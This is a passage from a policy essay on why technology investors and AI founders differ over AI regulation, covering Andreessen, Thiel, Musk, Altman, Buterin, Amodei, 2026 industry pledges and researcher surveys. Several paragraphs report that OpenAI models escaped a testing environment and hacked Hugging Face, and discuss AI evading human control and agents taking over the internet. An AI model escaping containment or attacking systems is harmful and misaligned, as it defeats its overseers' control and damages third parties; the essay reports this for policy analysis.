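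The toaster comparison misses the point because software can do damage its owner never intended without being alive. The OpenAI models that escaped a testing environment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face were also code that people owned. The complaint about testing is fairer, but Andreessen's own firm, a16z, has since suggested a test. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that a federal office could measure whether models can help with biological or nuclear attacks. It also suggests measuring whether they have "the ability to evade human control", which there would be little reason to test for if AI were like a toaster.

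### Big companies capture the rules

Andreessen borrows the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" from economics. Baptists supported Prohibition because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because it shut down their legal competitors. In the dispute over AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear the technology. The bootleggers are those who take advantage of the hysteria, according to SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary of his argument. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right about the danger. If he is right, a safety law could protect the companies most likely to cause a catastrophe from competition and still fail to prevent one.

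Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argue in *The Little Tech Agenda* that successful companies try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by surrounding themselves with regulations that startups, which they call "Little Tech", can't afford to follow. They call bad government policy the greatest threat to startups. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, previously spent more than eight years at Meta. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), he writes that a large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to a complicated law but a startup cannot. Some startups don't have even one full-time lawyer, according to a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*.

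Andreessen's example of capture is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He says that Congress meant it to deal with "too big to fail" banks, and that those banks are now much larger. This is weak evidence that the law made them larger, because some had already grown by buying failing rivals during the crisis. Congress also relaxed the law for medium-sized banks in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank, which served many startups, benefited from that change and failed in March 2023. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed weaker supervision. Relaxing rules for smaller companies can reduce the risk of capture, but can also leave a serious danger unsupervised.

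The simplest reply to the capture argument is that a law can exempt startups, as SB 53 largely does with its $500 million revenue threshold. Investors may worry that the threshold will fall or that other states will choose different ones, but that is an argument for a stable national threshold, not for leaving the largest developers unregulated.

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of capture in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also mainly blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's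 AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). The investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic in the dispute, which Nolan (2025) describes as part of a growing rift in Silicon Valley (*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The accusation of regulatory capture has some basis, since SB 53 would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a careless rival. But the rivals with the most to lose are other large companies, not startups. The capture argument also doesn't explain well why the big companies opposed SB 1047, though it explains OpenAI's 2026 request for stricter monitoring rules somewhat better. Even so, a rule can both help the company that proposes it and prevent accidents.

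Andreessen writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant to promote fear of AI is "probably a Bootlegger", but his own firm, a16z, also has a financial motive because it profits if AI companies grow quickly. Tech Policy Press' *The Little Tech Agenda is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* argues that the firm opposes consumer protection because such protection might reduce the value of its investments. In the Little Tech Agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz also complain that regulators block big companies from buying startups, which fits poorly with their hostility to those companies. Such purchases are one of the main ways that investors make money, but they also remove possible competitors to the big companies.

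Other startup advocates want the government to do more to check the power of big companies. One is the Little Tech Association, whose founding members include Y Combinator. A poll it commissioned found that 68% of Americans supported using existing antitrust laws against technology companies, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power*. A founder who fears domination by a few companies could therefore support more regulation if it restrains those companies.

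### Global limits lead to tyranny

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, fears what governments might do to prevent an AI catastrophe. He usually explains this in religious terms. According to Seen & Unseen, he said in a 2024 interview that the Antichrist, the deceiver who rises before the end of the world in Christian prophecy, would gain power by "talking about Armageddon all the time" and promising "peace and safety". In a 2025 lecture, he described a modern Antichrist as a "Luddite who wants to stop all science". His examples were the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, according to recordings quoted in Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025).

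The argument doesn't depend on the theology. Thiel said in the lectures that he could give "a lot of rational reasons" against a single world state, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) found them "surprisingly libertarian". In secular terms, the argument has five premises:

1. People who fear an AI catastrophe will demand limits on AI that apply in every country, because one country that ignores them could endanger everyone.
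2. Such limits work only if somebody can find and stop violators anywhere in the world.
3. An authority with that much power would in effect be a world government.
4. A world government would be likely to become a lasting tyranny, because no other state could oppose it or shelter people who fled from it.
5. The added danger of tyranny is greater than the danger from AI that the limits would remove.

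Thiel told the columnist Ross Douthat that a single world government is people's "default political solution" to existential risks (quoted in Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*). His remark is close to the first three premises. Andreessen puts the second premise more vividly in his a16z essay, where he describes AI as "like air" and asks whether stopping its spread would take "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers".

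Thiel wants people to count tyranny as an existential risk as well, so he doesn't have to deny that AI is dangerous. According to d'Ancona's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, he told Douthat that a one-world state would be "another type of a bad singularity". *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* reports that he was an early funder of MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In First Things' *The Pope and the Antichrist*, he and his co-author Sam Wolfe list AI beside climate change and nuclear weapons among the "existential dangers" that young people understand and fear.

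*EA as Antichrist*, an attempt to reconstruct Thiel's reasoning, attributes to him the further premises that AI seems to be the only source of technological growth in the near future and that without growth people will fight over limited resources. If both are true, limits on AI could increase the risk of war even if they never led to a world government. On this reconstruction, however, Thiel also thinks the threat from AI isn't very large, which would make his case much easier to defend.

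The fifth premise compares two disasters that have never happened. Suppose that extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad, that at most one of them will occur, and that the probabilities are these:

| | AI catastrophe | Lasting tyranny | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| No global limits | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Global limits, lower risk of tyranny | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Global limits, higher risk of tyranny | 4% | 10% | 14% |

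Global limits on AI are safer than doing nothing if they have a 4% chance of leading to world tyranny, but more dangerous if that chance is 10% and nothing else changes. The two policies are equally risky at 7%, and nobody can estimate the chance of tyranny precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that.

The result also depends on how bad each outcome is. If tyranny counts as only half as bad as extinction, because people might one day overthrow it, the limits are the better choice even with a 10% chance of tyranny (a weighted risk of 9%, compared with 10.5% for no limits). Thiel is right that someone who counts only the danger from AI leaves out part of the risk, but he gives no comparable reason to think that tyranny is the larger part.

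The second and third premises are easier to check against history. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites around the world for decades, and governments apply common aviation standards through another international body, but neither organization has become a world government. Thiel could reply that nuclear inspections failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb, and that a stricter system would need more power. That objection is good if a single violation could end the world.

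Andreessen's claim that AI is like air is less persuasive for frontier models, whose developers need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Inspectors could monitor those data centres without monitoring everyone's laptop. His claim will become stronger if training a dangerous model becomes cheap, because the authorities would then have to watch many more people.

None of this applies directly to SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, which bind companies through ordinary state law. An investor who opposes these laws as a step towards tyranny has to believe that small restrictions reliably lead to large ones. Andreessen does, writing that the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability" and citing government pressure on social media companies to remove more and more content. But California's legislators moved in the opposite direction when they followed SB 1047 with a weaker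 bill, SB 53.

Thiel's critics also point out that the theory serves his interests. In *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet at his theory of the Antichrist*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Palantir and other companies close to Thiel benefit from light regulation. Lichtenberg still thinks the theology may be sincere, and his better objection is that it ends the discussion. If AI safety researchers are "legionnaires" who unknowingly serve the Antichrist, as Thiel portrays them, there is no point in asking whether a particular rule is well designed.

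### Regulators cannot foresee the harm

The manifesto cites Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planners can never know as much as the people who buy and sell things. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, applied similar reasoning to new technology in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argued that people should be free to experiment by default, and that governments should usually deal with harms after they appear. In his view, officials who write rules for imagined harms will get many of them wrong and block useful products that nobody has thought of yet.

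This argument probably comes mostly from the general faith in markets that David Broockman and his colleagues measured in 2017. The argument would apply to almost any new product, and a person could accept it without having an opinion about how dangerous AI is.

Perault concludes that laws should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't tell manufacturers how to make hammers. Governments likewise left the internet's basic protocols alone and held people responsible for what they did online. Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals and terrorists, but says in his a16z essay that every proposed misuse he knows of is already illegal. He would enforce existing laws and use AI to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

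This works well for fraud, where the police can catch the offender and a court can compensate the victim, but badly for an engineered disease, because the attacker may not care about prison and no court can compensate millions of dead people. Nobody can do that much damage with a hammer, and governments do regulate the production of explosives and nuclear material. Pérez-Urbina adds that people who describe technology as a neutral tool can shift responsibility from its makers to "bad actors", and then treat the danger as something more technology will fix. That fairly describes Andreessen's plan, though better defences may still be worth building.

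Thierer does accept that some precaution may be justified against harm that is immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. People who want frontier safety rules believe that AI could cause such harm. They therefore disagree with Thierer mainly about the evidence for catastrophic AI risk, and much less about how to regulate technology in general.

Other thinkers whom libertarians admire also accepted rules against endangering people. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek wrote that a government could require special precautions with poisonous substances without undermining competition. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people could forbid an activity that put others at serious risk if they compensated anyone the ban put at a disadvantage. A company that trains a dangerous model exposes billions of people to a risk they never agreed to. On this view, some safety rules protect liberty,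 though they may also entitle developers to compensation.

Ignorance about a new model's abilities can also be a reason to regulate. Testing the model before release is a good way to find out what it can do, and incident reports provide the evidence that Perault wants lawmakers to use. a16z accepts part of this in its federal roadmap, which says that policy should rest on "evidence, not headlines".

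The roadmap would still require very little of developers. It suggests that a government office could test models for dangerous capabilities, but it doesn't propose making companies submit their models or delay a release if the results are bad. Developers would have to disclose who built a model, when they released it, its intended uses, its languages and its licence terms, but not whether anyone had checked if it could help make a weapon. These disclosures are close to the basic report that SB 53 requires even of smaller developers, and they leave out the safety plan and incident reports.

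### China takes the lead

Andreessen calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in his a16z essay. He believes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to spread that system abroad, so he wants the United States to develop and adopt AI as fast as possible. In its 2025 recommendations to the White House, a16z warned that rules that kept startups from competing could mean "surrendering America's leadership position".

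A person can accept this argument and still think AI is extremely dangerous, since the more powerful AI becomes, the more it matters which government has the best version. But the argument assumes that safety rules would slow American companies enough for them to lose their lead. It also assumes that Americans would control the technology if they won. If an American developer lost control of its model, the victims would be little better off than if the developer were foreign.

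At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Sacks warned that the United States could lose the AI race if it had "1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). He also cited a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm.

Hundreds of conflicting laws could well slow companies down, but that is a reason to have one national law and does little to settle what it should require. Having to publish a safety plan is unlikely to make a company with more than $500 million in revenue fall behind China. Strict licensing, or a long pause that applied only to American developers, would be a much more serious handicap. The survey is also in some tension with Sacks's fear of regulation, because people in China are far more optimistic about AI even though their government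 requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, largely to control political content.

Some startups also depend on the Chinese models that people who make this argument see as a threat. Axios reported that one of the Little Tech Association's first acts was to send the government a letter urging it not to ban access to Chinese open-source models. Founders who need a cheap model may care less about American leadership than about having a choice of suppliers.

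Anyone who accepts both the race argument and Thiel's argument has no acceptable way to slow AI, however dangerous it turns out to be. According to the race argument, America must not slow down alone because China would overtake it, and according to Thiel's, countries must not slow down together because enforcement would lead to tyranny.

A limited treaty between rivals might avoid both problems. Andreessen says America should follow Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union. Reagan competed with the Soviets, but in 1987 he also signed a treaty with them that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites, while both governments remained sovereign. AI would be harder to inspect in one respect, because a thief can copy a finished model onto a few hard drives, but the data centres that train frontier models are much harder to hide.

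## Why do some technology leaders fear AI catastrophe yet distrust government?

Marc Andreessen opposes most AI safety rules because he thinks the danger is imaginary. Some other technology leaders believe AI might kill enormous numbers of people, but they doubt that governments can prevent this, or they fear what governments would do with the power to try. In 2026 several of them asked for limits on AI anyway, and it is unclear whether they had changed their minds about AI or about government.

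### Two separate beliefs

The grid below sorts statements rather than people, because Elon Musk and Sam Altman have each said things that belong in different columns.

| | Wanted government to act | Doubted or opposed government action |
|---|---|---|
| **Feared catastrophe** | Musk, July 2017: be "proactive in regulation instead of reactive". Altman, May 2023: an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". Dario Amodei, November 2026: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." | Vitalik Buterin, November 2023: AI could become "the new apex species", but central control of it is dangerous too. Musk, February 2025: regulations "should be default gone". Altman, May 2025: government approval before release would be "disastrous". |
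| **Doubted catastrophe** | Satya Nadella of Microsoft, June 2023: "not at all worried" about human-level AI, a month after his company proposed a licensing agency | Andreessen, June 2023: the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone is a "category error" |

Amodei's line comes from VandeHei and Allen (2026), *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Two of the other placements are debatable. Musk was discussing regulation in general in 2025, although in 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20%. Altman had become much more optimistic in public by 2025. Peter Thiel, who fears that efforts to control AI would lead to a world government, belongs somewhere near the top right.

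### Elon Musk

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon". In 2017 he told American state governors that regulators usually act only after a product has hurt many people, and that with AI this would be too late.

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because he feared that Google would control AI, and left its board in 2018. In March 2023 he registered xAI, and later that month he signed an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. As a newcomer, xAI had little to lose from a pause that would have held back the leading laboratories.

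Musk's hostility to agencies goes well beyond AI. He mocked the Securities and Exchange Commission after it sued him in 2018, and in 2024 he threatened to sue the Federal Aviation Administration for proposing to fine his rocket company, SpaceX. He made his "default gone" remark while running President Trump's effort to cut federal agencies, and added that the government could always restore a rule if removing it proved a mistake. That is almost the opposite of his advice to the governors. He could reconcile the two positions by treating AI as the one exception. His support for SB 1047 fits that reading, but his lobbying against voluntary federal tests in May 2026 does not.

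### Sam Altman

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post he asked governments to regulate it. At the Senate on 16 May 2023, he proposed the strictest kind of rule, licensing by an agency that could also revoke a company's licence.

Altman's support for regulation had limits even then. Eight days later, he said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous for America's lead.

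Altman may have come to think the risk was smaller. In November 2023 he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and in a September 2024 essay the only specific harm he mentioned was disruption to jobs. If so, dropping the licensing idea was reasonable. But by May 2025 OpenAI also had much more to lose from a regulator. It had just announced a $40 billion funding round, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong rival model that January. Altman's change of position fit his company's interests at least as well as it fit any new evidence about safety.

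### Vitalik Buterin

Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network that no single company or government runs. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he agreed with Andreessen that most technology is good and that delaying it leads to deaths, but he made an exception for AI. He also rejected the usual remedy of letting one company or one group of governments build advanced AI under tight control, because whoever was in charge could dominate everyone else. Most of the Twitter followers he had polled preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, though a cryptocurrency founder's followers do not represent the wider public.

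His alternative was to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Better air filtering makes an engineered virus less dangerous whoever releases it, and software with mathematically proven security is harder to hack. People can build these things without a government's permission and without anyone deciding who the bad people are.

In January 2025 Buterin conceded that this might be too slow if superintelligence was only a few years away. He suggested making users, deployers and developers of AI liable for harm. If that was not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week, and the bodies could only approve all the chips together.

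This would be an enormous power, but its holders could not use it to shut down a rival while sparing a friend. Buterin evidently objects less to strong rules than to officials who can apply them selectively.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In September 2025 he put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%, but he does not consider this probability fixed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects the picture of AI developers rolling "cosmic dice", arguing that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model and whether anyone can make them hold the model back.

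Amodei has supported binding rules for years, and his demands have grown. In January 2026 he was warning against "doomerism" and recommending transparency rules and controls on chip exports to China, Semafor reported. By June he thought those measures were not enough. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay from that month, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. His main complaint about government is therefore that it is slow, a very different worry from Buterin's.

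Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and deprive people of its benefits, and that careful companies can make the technology safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that the pause Musk supported in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

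### What they prefer to regulation

The most common response among these leaders is to build the technology themselves before somebody worse does. Lawfare quotes Anthropic calling this "a calculated bet" on the grounds that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier. Musk reasoned similarly when he helped start OpenAI. But each founder who distrusted the existing laboratories gave them another competitor. OpenAI was a response to Google, Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and xAI was a response to OpenAI.

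Amodei argues that a careful company can lead others to improve their safety practices. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice "almost without fail". This is his own account, though OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish safety frameworks within a year of Anthropic's first one in September 2023, when governments were also pressing them to do so. Amodei admits that this method works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

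Engineers who know the models can write such a framework in weeks and revise it as they learn, faster than any legislature could. But they can also weaken it when a competitor gets ahead. Voluntary commitments to a government have a similar defect. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release, but they faced no specific penalty for breaking the promise, and it did not bind companies that had not joined.

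Defensive technology is the only one of these remedies that would also work against a reckless company. It is much better suited to stopping hackers and terrorists than to stopping a model that has escaped human control and can look for gaps in the defences faster than people can close them.

### Is talk of extinction marketing?

On 30 May 2023, Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Bill Gates signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement proposed no policy, so Altman could sign it and oppose SB 1047 a year later without contradicting himself.

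Sceptics suspect that such warnings are advertising, because saying a product might end the world implies that it is very powerful. Scientific American noted that one of Anthropic's calls for a slowdown came days after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the related point that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow in his September essay. A leading company may welcome a slowdown that also applies to its competitors.

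Most leaders of other companies with AI to sell played down the danger, which is evidence against the idea that fear was a way to sell AI. Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, Jeff Bezos called it "overhyped" in 2018, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. This evidence is limited, because large companies with other products had less need of a dramatic story than a new laboratory looking for money and staff.

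The dates are harder for sceptics to explain, because neither Altman nor Amodei can have invented the fear to help a company he did not yet have. Altman called AI a threat to humanity before OpenAI existed, and in June 2015 he joked that it would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Amodei co-wrote a paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he had shares in Anthropic.

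The warnings may therefore be both sincere and useful to the people who give them. Altman's public alarm faded as OpenAI grew, then returned in 2026, so business conditions probably affect how strongly he expresses it, even if they don't affect what he believes.

Fear of AI and distrust of government can be consistent, but distrust usually supports a particular kind of rule rather than no rule. Someone who thinks officials are slow or ignorant has a reason to favour liability over detailed rules, as Anthropic did in 2024. If the worry is that officials will abuse their power, that is a reason to want rules that leave them little discretion, such as those Buterin's chips would enforce. A leader who believes the danger is real and opposes every rule needs to argue that any rule would increase the danger, and Musk and Altman have not made that argument.

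Buterin is the most consistent of the four, though he has the least to lose by it, since he has no frontier AI company to regulate. He also recommends decentralised technology, which he builds himself.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures at the launch, and the total soon passed 1,300. According to Willison, the signatories also included leaders such as Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs his own AI company.

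They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They reasoned that no company or country could slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

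The prisoner's dilemma in that headline explains why people who distrust government might still ask for its help. Suppose two laboratories each score 3 points if both slow down and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each laboratory scores more by racing, whatever its rival does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both race and score 1, although both would prefer to slow down and score 3. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make slowing down the better choice, whatever the rival does.

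On this view, officials only have to enforce a limit that the laboratories cannot enforce on each other, which they can do without being wise about AI. Choosing that limit is harder and would require some of the expertise that critics think governments lack.

### Amodei's September call

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter and wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

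His plan had three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction, according to VandeHei and Allen. But ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Some supporters of regulation were also suspicious. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was a fool to say no rules were needed but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write them.

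### The antitrust suit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI company. The Associated Press reported that the plaintiffs considered the leaders' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement among competitors. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers lose when companies stop competing.

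Amodei had already written that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

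The suit may fail, since people who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily made an agreement. But it exposed a weakness in the idea that the industry can slow itself down without the state. Companies need the government's permission to agree privately on a speed limit, and if the government imposes the limit by law, the agreement is unnecessary.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and three other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". The accord refers only vaguely to possible future "laws or regulations", but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering making the commitments legally binding.

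Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" and gave no sign that he thought a law should follow. People who disagree about government can sign the same voluntary agreement, so their signatures are poor evidence of what any of them wants next.

The Accord at least led to some deadlines. On 3 December the White House said the companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported. By late October, lawmakers and White House officials regarded AI leaders as a growing political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026).

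### Amodei's plan for a law

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, Amodei published an outline for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes its five parts in detail:

- **Risk assessments** would begin when a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, because somebody can steal a model, or lose control of it, before its release.
- **Testing** would fall to government agencies or licensed third parties, and the government could block a release or even a training run.
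- **Embedded evaluators** would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks.
- **A speed limit** would stop companies from using a new frontier model to help build the next one for a set period. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
- **Capability thresholds** would hold back models that became too powerful for their safeguards. Amodei preferred this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for improving safety.

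Parekh calls the combination "close to a license to train". It goes further than licensing releases, which Altman had called disastrous, because officials could stop a model before it was built. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm even if they complied.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that evaluators and tests are fixed costs that big laboratories can absorb, but that the scheme "does not work at all" for the many small, customised models that businesses use. Rules for frontier models would not cover most of these. His objection is stronger against the capability thresholds, because a cheap model may one day be powerful enough to cross them, and a small company might have to pay for tests to show that its model is below them. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small downloadable models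 because users can remove their safeguards.

Anthropic adopted its own speed limit of only 14 days on the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The newspaper attributed the difference to pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its share price had fallen below its initial level the week before. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might be expected to offer a limit this short when it wants everyone to slow down but cannot be sure that anyone will follow. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which was a larger sacrifice.

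Within hours, Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The industry would raise the limits as companies proved their safeguards. Parekh notes that the proposal specifies no role for government and no means of enforcement. He also reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September.

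### More trust in government, or more fear of AI?

Fear explains most of Amodei's change of position. Two developments in AI persuaded him in September: its growing role in building its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face. He gave no sign of thinking better of Congress, which he had compared to Treebeard from *The Lord of the Rings* three months before, but he did lose confidence in voluntary restraint. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves.

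Amodei's plan also reflects some new distrust of officials. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined its abilities, according to Fortune (2026). The government could already block a model. Amodei now wanted a stronger regulator, but also a more predictable one that followed a defined procedure so that its decisions would not be arbitrary or secret.

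Altman's position is harder to interpret. OpenAI supported stricter state laws and voluntary federal tests during 2026, which is some evidence that he trusts government more, or at least resists it less. Yet when he and Brockman set out limits for superintelligence, the most dangerous case, they left the government out.

Musk changed his position least. He endorsed the general direction of Amodei's September call four months after lobbying against voluntary tests, but neither that endorsement nor the Accord required him to obey an official. Buterin made his proposals in 2025, before any of these events, and tied them to a forecast of how soon superintelligence might arrive. He too became willing to accept more control as the danger seemed closer, but he designed the controls so that he would not have to trust the people running them.

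## How do AI researchers' policy views differ from those of founders and investors?

AI researchers in the United States worry more that the government will regulate AI too little than too much, as does the public. It is harder to say how far they differ from founders, because hardly any question has been put to both groups. A 2017 survey of founders covered taxes, unions and markets, while surveys of researchers mostly cover AI.

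### What worries researchers most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers posted online since 2020 and analysed 4,260 completed replies. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and only a quarter worked in the United States.

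The published response rate of 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey. The analysis used replies from 4.3% of the people invited, so the sample is large but may not be representative.

Of the respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. In an official survey of the British public a year earlier, the figures were 57% and 28%.

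The researchers also answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" No single worry dominated. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, such as human extinction or a rogue AI taking over, accounted for 3.4%.

The 3.4% figure leaves out some people with closely related fears. O'Donovan and colleagues counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4.0%. They might also have counted the fear that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon under malicious use, although California's SB 53 treats that use of AI as a catastrophic risk. The figure is therefore a fair estimate of how many researchers put extinction first, but too low for how many put some kind of catastrophe first.

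### Why 3% does not contradict the forecasts

Forecasting surveys give a much more alarming impression. The best-known series is by the research group AI Impacts, which in 2023 asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Roughly 40% gave a catastrophic outcome more than a 10% chance (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

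Both results can be true because estimating the chance of a catastrophe is different from naming one's greatest worry. A researcher can think that AI might kill everyone and still worry most about fake news, because it is already causing harm.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between risk estimates and priorities among AI risk specialists who answered both kinds of question. The study used the Delphi method to consult 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons and could revise their own. On average, they gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions, but only 21.6% of the experts put that risk among their top three concerns.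 The two figures are not fully comparable, because experts estimated probabilities only for the risks they knew best, while everyone chose top concerns from the full list.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that forecasting surveys treat researchers as able to see the future and hide how uncertain they are. This is a reasonable complaint, because writing AI papers does not make anyone good at predicting extinction. But they go too far when they present their 3% figure as a corrective to the concern with long-term risks. The figure measures what researchers put first, which is a poor guide to what they want governments to prevent. People can want protection from a risk that isn't their main concern, as they do when they buy flood insurance.

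The specialists' probabilities should also be discounted heavily. The study counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to democracy as a "catastrophe", and the financial loss is far easier to imagine within five years. The panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

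### Do researchers want more regulation?

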